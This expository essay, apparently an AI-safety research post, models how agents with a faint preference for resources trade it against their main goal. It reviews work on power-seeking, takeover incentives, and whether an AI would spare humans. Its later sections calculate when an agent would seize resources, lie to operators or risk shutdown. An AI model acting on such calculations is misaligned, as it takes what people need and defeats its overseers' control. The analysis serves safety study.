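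A toy model in the same paper, the Bit Universe, can separate the two motives. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in every region except h, to which it is indifferent. If the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, then under every best plan the agent burns all the bits in h, or all but one.

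Now suppose h has three bits and there is only one 0 elsewhere. The agent has to burn one bit in h to change that 0 into a 1. After that, burning none, one or both of the remaining bits is equally good for M, so a strict tie-breaker for energy makes the agent burn both.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute leaves less room for the others. They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute and use the freed room to raise one that its objective includes.

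One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. The human's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the robot's objective is only the sum of revenue and engagement, the total can rise at first, to 20 when all four are at 5. But the robot keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

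The robot has no preference about diversity, even as a tie-breaker. Diversity falls because it competes with revenue for the same space. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a system will often push variables outside its objective to extreme values, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives conditions under which it must. They also assume that more of an included attribute always raises the objective. This rules out saturation, the case in which a tie-breaker would matter most.

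Their paper does show that the choice among equally good plans can matter. In the worst case, a robot gains a tiny amount of one included attribute while destroying a huge amount of an omitted one, and the human can do no better than switch it off at once. They also consider an "efficient" robot, which avoids a state if some other feasible state does at least as well on the objective and changes the world less. In effect, this robot breaks ties in favour of changing less. If its objective includes the attributes that currently matter most to the human, small improvements in the objective are guaranteed to help. A tie-breaker for resources would often favour plans that change the world more.

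### Blind or almost blind

A strict tie-breaker affects whether the agent takes extra resources only if taking them leaves M exactly unchanged, once the agent has counted their usefulness, the effort of getting them and the risk of trouble. If taking them raises M, the agent does so anyway, and if it lowers M, the agent leaves them, however much R it would gain. Even a change in M of a billionth of a point is enough to decide what the agent does.

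Open-ended goals in the real world are usually almost, but not completely, blind to resources, because money and computing power could nearly always help or hurt a little. Complete blindness is more likely when the agent can no longer affect what M measures, for example after a job has received its final grade, or when designers have deliberately made the agent indifferent.

In principle, this makes a strict tie-breaker easy to neutralise. Suppose M subtracted a billionth of a point for every dollar the agent acquired. An agent with a strict tie-breaker would never take a dollar that the main goal didn't justify, even if millions were available. A weighted agent with w = 0.001 would behave almost as before, because the weight it gives each dollar is a million times the penalty.

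## What happens when near ties count as ties?

The penalty of a billionth of a point per dollar stops a strict tie-breaker from taking money, but it hardly affects an agent that treats every plan within 0.01 points of the best as tied. That agent can take $10 million before the penalty exceeds its tolerance.

A tolerance also makes the preference for resources affect choices regularly. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, and M for each plan is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The top two values are almost never equal, but they lie within 0.01 of each other with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996.

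On average, about ten other plans fall within 0.01 of the best one, and the near-tie agent takes whichever has the most R. If R is also a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to M, the agent gets an average R of about 0.91, compared with 0.5 for an agent with a strict tie-breaker. In exchange, the near-tie agent gives up less than 0.005 of M on average.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

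One family of learning algorithms from Skalse and colleagues applies the tolerance to each action. For every action in every situation, the agent keeps two running estimates. One is the discounted main-goal reward it can expect after taking the action, and the other is the same for its lower-priority goal, which here is resources. Call them Q₁ and Q₂. At each step, the agent goes through this procedure:

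1. Find the highest Q₁ and discard every action more than τ below it.
2. Among the remaining actions, find the highest Q₂ and discard every action more than τ below that.
3. Pick at random from whatever is left.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the agent has three options. Continuing the job has a Q₁ of 5 and a Q₂ of 0. Renting a spare server first has a Q₁ of 4.995 and a Q₂ of 2. Dropping the job to trade shares has a Q₁ of 4.9 and a Q₂ of 50. The agent discards share trading and rents the server.

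Now and then the agent takes a random action instead, so that it keeps learning about all the actions. After each action, it updates both estimates.

The tolerance is there because an agent that is still learning will rarely have equal estimates for two equally good actions. Skalse and colleagues explain that the agent may wrongly discard an action that is tied for best if the tolerance shrinks faster than the estimates settle. So the agent may need some tolerance even to break exact ties properly.

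They prove that the agent ends up with strict priorities if τ is smaller than the smallest difference in true value between any two actions in any situation. They call this condition "quite strong" because that difference is generally unknown in advance. For larger τ, they prove a weaker guarantee that, in the long run, the agent's main-goal return falls short of the best possible by at most τ/(1 − γ).

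### How small losses add up

At τ = 0.01, that limit is 1 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.999. The agent can lose up to τ at every step, and the limit is the discounted total of those losses.

This happens because, in the version based on the standard Q-learning method, Q₁ is calculated as if the agent will do its best for the main goal from the next step on. So the agent compares behaving perfectly throughout with lapsing slightly once and then behaving perfectly, and it accepts the lapse. At the next step it makes the same comparison and lapses again.

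A one-situation example in the same paper reaches the limit. One action earns, say, 0.01 of main-goal reward at every step, and the other earns nothing. Choosing the second action once loses 0.01, which is within the tolerance, so if that action brings clearly more resources, the agent chooses it every time. At γ = 0.99, these losses add up to the entire main-goal return, and the agent gets 0 when it could have had 1.

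Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, had already proposed a remedy. Setting the tolerance for each step at (1 − γ)L keeps the total loss within a limit L. With γ = 0.999 and a limit of 1, the agent may lose only 0.001 per step. They applied their method to route planning for a car that can drive itself on some roads. When the driver is alert, the planner accepts up to 10 seconds of extra expected travel time to use more of those roads.

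This remedy is strict because the agent can't carry unused allowance from one step to the next. At 0.001 per step, it can never take an action that loses 0.5, even if it loses nothing at any other step. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) point out that such rules restrict the agent too much, and that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best ones a total limit would allow. So if the lower-priority goal is resources, a small tolerance per step protects well against a single grab that does large damage to the higher-priority goal, but less well against constant small ones.

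### A tolerance on the whole plan

The alternative is to apply the tolerance once, to the expected result of the whole policy. This is the rule Miura and colleagues solve for. The agent picks the policy that is best for the next goal among those whose expected main-goal loss is at most τ. The total expected loss then can't exceed τ, however many steps the agent takes.

But the best policy may now involve choosing at random. In their example, one route has a penalty of 0 on the main goal and 1 on the secondary goal, and the other has a penalty of 1 on the main goal and 0 on the secondary goal. With a tolerance of 0.3, the best policy takes the second route with probability 0.3, so its expected penalty on the main goal is 0.3, the most the tolerance allows.

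The same thing happens in the database example. With τ = 0.2, the agent picked plan C and its $50, because plan D loses a full point of M. If the agent can randomise, it does better on R by choosing D with probability 0.2 and B otherwise. Its average M is then 99.8, which is just within the tolerance, and its average credit is $2,004. One time in five, it neglects part of the job and takes $10,000, which the tolerance allows because it limits only the average loss.

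Shakerinava and colleagues trace this need for randomness to the axioms of utility theory. Maximising one goal under a limit on another violates both independence and continuity, whereas strict priority violates only continuity. The best policy under such a limit can also depend on where the agent starts.

The limit works only if the agent keeps count of what it has already given up. If it makes a new plan for each job and allows itself a new tolerance of 0.2 points each time, it can lose 20 points over 100 jobs without breaking the rule.

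Skalse and colleagues have a second family of algorithms, which applies the tolerance to the whole policy. During training, the weight on M rises whenever the policy's score on M falls more than τ below the level it had reached, and drops when the score is above that limit. This resembles training on a weighted preference, except that the weight keeps changing. In the database example, the weight would settle where B and D are equally good, at about 0.0001 points of M per dollar. Skalse and colleagues also shrink τ towards zero during training, so they are aiming for strict priority in the end.

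In one test by Skalse and colleagues, the agent had to steer a car through a busy junction, with avoiding collisions as its first priority and reaching its destination as its second. The task was so hard that, with every algorithm they tried, the car collided about as often as one moving at random. The lexicographic agents still got better at reaching the destination. The researchers count this as failing gracefully, which is reasonable when the second goal is to arrive. If the second goal were to collect resources, an agent that could make no progress on its main goal would presumably still collect them.

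### Agents that never finish

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, by Alperen Tercan and Vinayak Prabhu, examines what goes wrong when the tolerance for each action is large enough to matter. In their simplest maze, the main goal is to reach a target square and the secondary goal is to avoid bad squares. The direct route takes two steps but crosses a bad square, while the detour takes four steps.

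Suppose reaching the target is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. The detour lowers M by about 0.0197, so the agent takes it only if the tolerance is at least that large. Once the agent is next to the target, however, waiting one step lowers M by only 0.01. Waiting is within the tolerance and doesn't touch any bad squares, so under this rule the agent never has a reason to step onto the target. Tercan and Prabhu show that one tolerance can allow the detour and forbid the waiting only if γ is below about 0.62, and γ is usually close to 1.

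In the maze, the agent gains nothing by waiting. If each extra step brought in a little money, an agent that broke near ties in favor of money would never finish, because it would always rate finishing on the next step as almost as good as finishing now.

A taller maze shows a different fault. It has four rows of bad squares, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. The first and last rows have a penalty of 5 and the middle two a penalty of 4, so it would be natural to go around the first and last rows and walk through the middle two. No fixed tolerance gives this result. Because of discounting, a detour loses about 0.018 of M at the start and about 0.020 near the target, so a tolerance that allows the last detour also allows all the earlier ones.

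The difference is small in a maze with about ten steps, but it grows with distance. If a reward of 1 is 500 steps away and γ is 0.99, its discounted value is less than 0.007. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 then treats every action as tied, including those that abandon the job, and chooses by R alone. So a fixed tolerance leaves the most room for resource-seeking at the start of a long project.

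These faults matter less for the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues because, as Tercan and Prabhu note, those algorithms require a very small tolerance. Tercan and Prabhu's own solution is to adjust the whole policy directly, making changes that improve the lower-priority goal without harming the higher-priority one. With this method, 7 of 10 training runs in one maze produced a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time, and 4 of 10 did in another.

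Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid choosing a tolerance. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier methods need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. They set the tolerance to zero by default and require each training update to leave the higher-priority goals no worse, to a first approximation. This still allows some loss because, as Tercan and Prabhu point out, if the score is shaped like a curved hill, even a small step in a direction that starts out level leads slightly downhill.

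*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which is about training agents to follow norms, includes a version with fixed thresholds but concedes that the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary". An engineer who builds in a threshold knows what it is, but if an agent picked up a tolerance by accident during training, nobody would know how large it was or whether it applied to single actions or whole plans.

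### Choices that run in a circle

A near-tie rule can also make an agent's choices inconsistent. Take three plans and a tolerance of 0.5:

| Plan | M | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 9.6 | 1 |
| Z | 9.2 | 2 |

Suppose the agent compares plans two at a time. X and Y differ by 0.4 on M, which counts as a tie, so it picks Y for its resources. Y and Z also differ by 0.4, so it picks Z. But X and Z differ by 0.8, which is too much to count as a tie, so it picks X. It prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z.

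A trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent has plan X, and the trader offers to swap it for Y, then Y for Z, then Z for X, for a fee of 0.1 units of R each time. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up back at plan X with 0.3 fewer units of R. Even without a trader, an agent that keeps revising its plan and compares each revision only with the current version can drift from 10 to 9.6 to 9.2 and lower, as long as nobody offers it the original plan again.

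The mathematician Duncan Luce named the underlying structure a semiorder in 1956. His example was a long row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last. A person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups but can easily tell the first from the last, so two cups can each be indistinguishable from a third and still taste different from each other.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people can choose in circles for this reason. He offered them a series of gambles in which the prize fell from $5 to $4 in small steps while the chance of winning rose. Several people took the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series and the better odds when they were far apart. Tversky had selected his subjects because they had shown signs of this in an earlier session, so we can't infer from his experiment how common it is.

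The circle disappears if the agent measures the tolerance from the best available plan. With all three plans available, the best M is 10, so X and Y qualify and the agent picks Y. If X, which the agent didn't choose, is no longer available, the best M is 9.6, so Z also qualifies and the agent switches from Y to Z.

Suppose plan X relies on a tool that the operators switch off for safety reasons. The agent wasn't using the tool, but losing it lowers the standard by which the agent judges its other plans, so the agent now takes twice the resources. Adding a plan with a higher M would have the opposite effect. An experimenter could look for the same pattern in a language model by adding and removing options that the model doesn't choose.

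An agent can ignore small differences consistently. With a fixed threshold of 9.5, it treats X and Y as equally good for the main goal and Z as worse, and it picks Y whether or not X is available. Rounding M to the nearest whole number has the same result here, and Skalse and colleagues mention low-precision numbers as one way to build in a tolerance. But any scheme like this treats some nearly equal scores as different. Rounding, for example, separates 9.49 from 9.51 but treats 9.51 and 10.49 as the same. A fixed threshold also makes every improvement above it worthless to the main goal.

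### A cap compared with a price

A weighted preference avoids the circle and the dependence on unchosen plans, because it gives each plan its own score. It also handles the size of a gain differently. Suppose an agent's best plan scores 10 on M and brings no resources, and someone offers the agent one alternative at a time.

| Offer | Near-tie rule, τ = 0.5 | Weighted, w = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
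| Lose 0.4 of M, gain 1 unit of R | Accepts | Refuses |
| Lose 0.4 of M, gain 100 units of R | Accepts | Accepts |
| Lose 0.6 of M, gain 1 million units of R | Refuses | Accepts |

The weighted agent gives up M only if it gains at least 100 units of R for each point lost. The near-tie agent limits how much M it will lose but ignores how much R it gains in return. Even that limit can fail, because the agent would accept the third offer in two instalments that each lose 0.3 points of M, if it judged each instalment separately.

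## How does resource-taking grow as the agent becomes more capable?

A weighted agent would lose 0.6 points of M for a million units of R, and offers like that become more common as an agent grows more capable. To see how much more it takes, suppose that the agent always knows exactly what a plan will cost and bring in. A weighted agent then takes extra resources whenever

w × (gain in R) > loss in M.

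With w = 0.000001, the agent gives up a point of M for anything over a million units of R. A more capable agent with the same w can take far more, for three reasons. It can reach more resources, so the possible gain is larger. It can take them with less effort and less disruption to its main job, so the loss is smaller. It can also think of more plans, so it is more likely to find one whose gain in R, multiplied by w, exceeds its loss in M.

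Having more plans to choose from can increase resource-taking even if no plan brings in more than before. Suppose the earlier agent, whose plans have random values of M and R between 0 and 1, gives R a weight of 0.000001. With 1,000 plans, its pick has an average R barely above 0.5, about what it would get by ignoring R, because the best few plans usually differ by about 0.001 on M, far more than R can make up. With a billion plans, about a thousand lie within 0.000001 of the best on M, and the average R of its pick rises to about 0.98, while it gives up only about 0.00000002 points of M. As the number of plans grows, the gap between the best ones shrinks, and so does δ/K, the weight below which the agent is sure to act like a strict tie-breaker.

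### Linear, logarithmic and bounded preferences

So far the weighted agent has valued every unit of R equally. At w = 0.000001, if its reachable resources grow from a thousand units to a billion, their contribution to its score grows from 0.001 points to 1,000, which is ten times the score for a perfect job when M is scored out of 100.

An agent might instead value each doubling of its resources equally, as people roughly do with money. Its score is then M + w ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm. Or the value it places on resources might approach a ceiling, as in the score M + wR/(R + 1,000,000). The table gives the contribution of R in each case, with w = 0.000001.

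| R | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000007 | 0.000000001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.000014 | 0.0000005 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.000001 |

R would need more than 434,000 digits for the logarithmic preference to outweigh one point of M. Even with a weight 100,000 times larger, a billion units would contribute only about 2 points. So the shape of the preference can matter more than its weight. If we know only that an agent gives resources "a weight of one in a million", we can predict little about what it would do with a billion units in reach.

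As R approaches zero, ln R falls without limit, so this agent would sacrifice any amount of M to avoid being left with no resources, for example after a shutdown. Using ln(1 + R) instead removes this problem and makes almost no difference when R is large.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) mentions bounded utility as one way to keep an agent from making catastrophic trade-offs. For a faint preference, the bound has to apply to R. With the bounded preference in the table, the agent never gives up more than a millionth of a point of M, however many resources it can reach. A bound on M alone would make things worse, because if M can't exceed 100 and R has no limit, a linear agent will eventually give up its whole main goal for resources.

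### What happens as resources get cheaper

A limit on how much M an agent gives up doesn't necessarily limit how much it takes. Suppose a billion units are within reach and taking each one lowers M by p points. The table shows how many units each agent takes. The near-tie agent has a tolerance of 0.01, both weighted agents have w = 0.000001, and the logarithmic one uses ln(1 + R).

| Price p | Strict tie-breaker | Near-tie rule | Weighted, linear | Weighted, logarithmic |
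| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 100,000 | 1 billion | 9 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10 million | 1 billion | 999 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 999,999 |
| 0 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The linear agent takes no resources until the amount of M it must give up per unit drops below w, and then it takes all of them. If each unit requires giving up 10⁻⁷ points of M, the agent gives up 100 points to get the billion units.

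The logarithmic agent keeps taking resources until the next unit is worth no more than p, the amount of M it gives up per unit. This happens at R = w/p − 1, so the total M it gives up never exceeds w, a millionth of a point. But when p falls by a factor of a thousand, the agent takes about a thousand times as much. The near-tie agent can also give up only a fixed amount of M, its tolerance. If greater capability makes p very small, both agents can end up with a great deal of resources at little loss to their main goals.

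An agent with a strict tie-breaker takes resources only when doing so doesn't lower M at all, and then it takes everything. For example, if staff would object to the agent using the company's idle servers, and their objections would lower M even slightly, the agent uses none, whether there are ten or ten million.

As an agent becomes more capable, taking resources usually reduces its main goal, M, by less but still reduces it, so a strict tie-breaker's behaviour often stays the same. An exception is when M counts people's complaints but not the harm itself. If the agent becomes able to take servers without anyone ever finding out, nobody complains, and taking them doesn't reduce M.

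The strict tie-breaker and the weighted agents behave alike when taking resources doesn't set back their main goal at all, and when it sets that goal back a lot. They differ when the setback is small, and greater capability can reduce the setback from large to small for many resources.

### When the main goal already calls for resources

Resources often help with the main goal, M, and then a faint preference for them may add little. The agent takes each further unit if the unit's usefulness to M plus w exceeds what the agent gives up to get it. The preference changes the decision only if usefulness alone falls short of that loss by less than w.

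Suppose that R units of computing power raise M by 1 − e^(−R/1,000), and each unit carries a penalty of 0.00000001 points. Without any faint preference, the agent stops at about 11,500 units, because the next unit would raise M by less than the penalty. A linear weight of half the penalty adds only about 700 units. If the weight is twice the penalty, the agent takes everything within reach. For a goal like making as many paperclips as possible, where another unit always raises M by more than the penalty, the agent takes everything with or without a faint preference.

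How much a faint preference adds therefore depends on how many main goals call for more and more resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a formal argument about this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They measure the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − r(s)].

V(s) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from s. Subtracting r(s), the reward for already being in s, leaves only future rewards, and the factor in front rescales the result to a single step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

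Their main argument relies on symmetry. Suppose going left leads to a few states, and going right leads to a copy of those states plus some others. For every reward function that favours left, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours right. Under some further conditions, right must therefore be optimal for at least half of the possible rearrangements of any reward function. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, and a related result implies that agents maximising their long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. In *Pac-Man*, for instance, a player that dies is stuck on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states.

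The theorems don't cover resource accumulation. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their results apply to optimal policies in finite environments, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They also describe an environment where going to a more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

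Tarsney also has a more general model that applies more directly to resources, in which an agent chooses among options that lead to different sets of possible gambles. If one option expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, an agent with random goals will choose it with probability 1, because it can then improve on its previous best gamble by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will also accept a small enough loss to get this option. Tarsney thinks money, energy and compute may have this effect, but says the comparison is considerably idealised.

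Most real choices expand some possibilities and shrink others. In a version of one of Tarsney's examples, there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, which makes it certain of success. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't say which option it would prefer.

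Tarsney expects the argument to predict behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Most such agents would find that power tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or had to give up a lot to get it. If an agent already expects to do very well, its main goal may be close to saturation, and then even a small w can exceed the remaining usefulness of resources for that goal. But Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an intrinsic aversion to power is no less likely than an attraction to it. So w could be negative, and we would need a specific reason, such as how the agent was trained, to expect it to be positive.

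### How much power?

Thorstad mainly objects that the theorems show too little about how much power agents would pursue. In his 2024 and 2026 papers, he separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which he thinks the theorems don't establish.

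He also questions whether an argument based on rearranging rewards applies to a real agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed. The same may be true of an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training.

In another of Thorstad's examples, a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. He concludes that either the danger has an easy fix or sensible agents don't care how many states an option leads to, in which case the argument about shutdown fails too.

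These are good objections to inferring an agent's goals from a count of possible ones, but they do less to rule out that a particular agent has a faint intrinsic preference for resources. Such an agent has a reason to stay out of Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, because the agent would control nothing there.

Thorstad's question about the amount of power still needs an answer, which depends on the size of the loss, the weight w, and how the preference scales with resources. Suppose M counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 points. An agent with a linear preference and w = 0.000001 would accept that loss to gain more than a billion units of resources. An agent with a logarithmic preference and the same weight would not accept it for any amount of resources that could physically exist.

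Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that strips a region of resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad's 2024 paper replies that such trade-offs are familiar from moral philosophy, and that designers could give the region where humans live a large weight. If the agent's preference for resources is linear, a larger weight only postpones the problem. If designers multiply the loss by a thousand, the agent will still strip the region once it can gain a thousand times as much. If the preference is bounded, a large enough weight on humans prevents this however much the agent can reach.

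### Spending and hoarding

An agent that takes a lot of resources may spend them all on its main goal. R is then low, because R counts only the resources left at the end.

Suppose spending x units gives M = ln x, so the next unit adds about 1/x to M. A strict tie-breaker spends everything, because each unit still increases M. A linear agent with w = 0.000001 stops spending at a million units, because after that, spending a unit adds less to M than keeping it adds to the score. If the agent has only 10,000 units, it spends them all, as the tie-breaker would. If it has a billion, it keeps 99.9 per cent of them, and M is 13.8 instead of the 20.7 it could have reached by spending them all.

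As the agent in this example gets richer, its faint preference for resources becomes the main influence on how it uses its wealth. This effect depends on the preference being linear in R. An agent that values ln(1 + R) at the same weight spends nearly all of its billion units and keeps about 1,000. An agent with a strict tie-breaker keeps only the units that can no longer increase M.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that if training gives an AI a goal with a hundred pieces, at least one piece can probably always benefit a little from more energy. He thinks that would be enough to make the AI want to build a shell around the Sun and collect all its light. Even if that piece has a tiny weight, the AI would keep taking energy for it once the other 99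 are satisfied, as long as the gain outweighs what the AI gives up to get the energy.

### Would an AI spare humans if it cared about them slightly?

The question in Yudkowsky's title raises the same issue for an AI with a faint preference for human survival rather than for resources.

Yudkowsky is replying to people who think that an AI with the whole solar system to use would leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that built a shell around the Sun to collect its energy would give up less than a billionth of that energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault can afford that, but he won't hand it over unless he wants to, and an AI that didn't care about humans would have no reason to leave the gap.

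Sparing humans would mean giving up a tiny but nonzero amount of light, so the form of the AI's concern for humans matters a great deal. If that concern is a strict tie-breaker, it has no effect as long as the extra light helps the main goal at all. A small weight could be enough to save everyone. For a faint preference for resources, however, the strict tie-breaker is the safer form.

Suppose an AI values human survival and also gives resources a linear weight of 0.000001. If the Sun's whole output is a billion units and the AI's main goal has no use for them, the sunlight that reaches the Earth is worth a little under half a millionth of a point. The AI leaves the Earth that light if it values human survival more than that. Capturing the light of other stars as well wouldn't make the Earth's share any less valuable to it. If it valued resources logarithmically, the Earth's share would be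 worth less and less as it gained resources, though never quite nothing. Whether the size of the universe protects the Earth therefore depends partly on how the AI values additional resources.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems are fairly likely to care about humans a little. People spend much more than a millionth of their resources on creatures too weak to demand anything, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to be entirely different. The messier a mind's preferences are, the better the chance that at least one of them favours the weak. He also thinks sparing them would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against humans would matter more than the resources. Even so, he has put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and he considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely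 cause.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mostly disagree with him about what the AI would give that small weight to. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their 2025 book, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". Even then, the AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish to destroy humanity. It might copy people's brains into a simulation to save matter, or decide nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

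An AI's other preferences would also interfere with a preference for preserving humans. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to change them first. So, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it all of our values at a low weight.

Christiano finds this unconvincing because he thinks someone who tries to help a group of creatures and sees that they hate the result will normally try something else. That seems right for an AI that wants to help the people in front of it, but it assumes the AI cares what they think of the help, which is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

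A faint preference for resources could also miss its apparent target. In the maze game, for example, the agent sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. An AI that cared only about the number in an account could satisfy that preference by editing the number, without taking anything from anyone. But a preference for energy, land, money or computing power could lead it to take things that people need, so a preference for resources can be wrong in many details and still be dangerous. Concern for humans probably has to be much more exact to benefit them.

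## Would such an agent risk its main goal for a large gain in power?

People usually defend the things they need, so an agent that tries to take them may fail and lose what it already has. Suppose an agent is on course to do its job perfectly, with M at 100, and sees a chance to seize G units of resources. The attempt succeeds with probability p, in which case M stays at 100. If it fails, the operators shut the agent down and M falls to 0. If the agent doesn't try, M stays at 100 and it gets no extra resources.

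Trying lowers the agent's average M by 100(1 − p) and raises its average R by Gp. A strict tie-breaker refuses unless p is exactly 1. Under the near-tie rule with τ = 1, the agent tries if 100(1 − p) is at most 1, so p must be at least 0.99. A weighted agent tries if wGp is greater than 100(1 − p), which means

p > 100/(100 + wG).

If the agent values resources logarithmically, ln(1 + G) replaces G. The table gives the chance of success each agent needs before it will try, with w = 0.000001.

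| Agent | G = 1 million | G = 1 billion | G = 1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict tie-breaker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Near-tie rule, τ = 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Weighted, linear | 99.01% | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| Weighted, logarithmic | 99.999986% | 99.999979% | 99.999972% |

For a possible gain of a million units, the near-tie agent and the linear agent are almost equally cautious. For a trillion, the linear agent will attempt the gain even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the operators will shut it down. The logarithmic agent must be nearly certain of success in every case. When the possible gain grows from a million units to a trillion, the risk of failure it will accept only doubles, from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 3.6 million.

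The near-tie agent ignores the size of the prize, so it would also take a 1 per cent risk of losing everything for a single extra dollar. If it applies its tolerance to each gamble separately, it has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 such gambles. If it can choose at random, it can make an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of failure, as long as it does so with a probability of at most 0.1, which keeps the overall risk within 1 per cent.

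These results depend on how much the agent has to lose. If failure lowers M by only one point, the strict tie-breaker still refuses, but the near-tie agent tries at any odds, and the linear agent tries for a million units once its chance of success is above 50 per cent.

### Carlsmith's account of the incentives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a more general version of this calculation in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning one that seeks power in ways its developers didn't intend, with its best alternative. The choice depends on the AI's estimated chance of success and on four attitudes:

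- Satisfaction: how good the alternative is for the AI.
- Ambition: how much it values the power it would gain.
- Inhibition: how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way.
- Failure aversion: how much it dislikes the outcomes where it tries and fails.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live on the run.

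In the gamble above, the linear agent's ambition is wG, its failure aversion is 100 points, and it has no inhibitions. Suppose the attempt also requires lying to the operators, and M counts the lie as a loss of 5 points whether or not the attempt succeeds. The near-tie agent now refuses even if success is certain, because 5 points is more than its tolerance. The strict tie-breaker also refuses, as it would over any loss. The linear agent still tries if the prize is large enough, which at a 99.9 per cent chance of success means a little over 5 million units.

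Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Its aversion to failure would then hardly matter, and it could probably find a path that avoided its inhibitions, so even a slight advantage from taking over would be enough to motivate it. An earlier version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), considers an AI that takes over the world only to keep checking that it has made a single paperclip. The plan would look much less appealing if the attempt carried even a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed.

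A small weight w on resources fits the classic argument well. As the risk of failure and the agent's inhibitions approach zero, any positive w becomes enough to motivate a takeover. A strict tie-breaker would motivate one only if both were exactly zero, and a plan to take over the world always has some chance of failing.

Carlsmith focuses mainly on AIs that want power for some further purpose, and he considers stories about AIs that value it for its own sake much less central. But the second kind would more easily meet one of his conditions, which concerns how long a period the AI cares about. An AI that wants power in order to use it has to care about a period long enough to gain it and then use it, while an AI that simply likes holding resources only has to care about the period in which it gains them.

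A commenter on the 2024 post objected that an AI could get much of what it wants lawfully, by selling its work and buying things, so a takeover might not be worth even a small sacrifice. The option to trade can matter a lot for a linear agent. Suppose the agent could earn 900 million units by trading, or try to seize a billion and lose everything if it failed. It would need a 91 per cent chance of success to justify the attempt, compared with 9 per cent if it could not trade.

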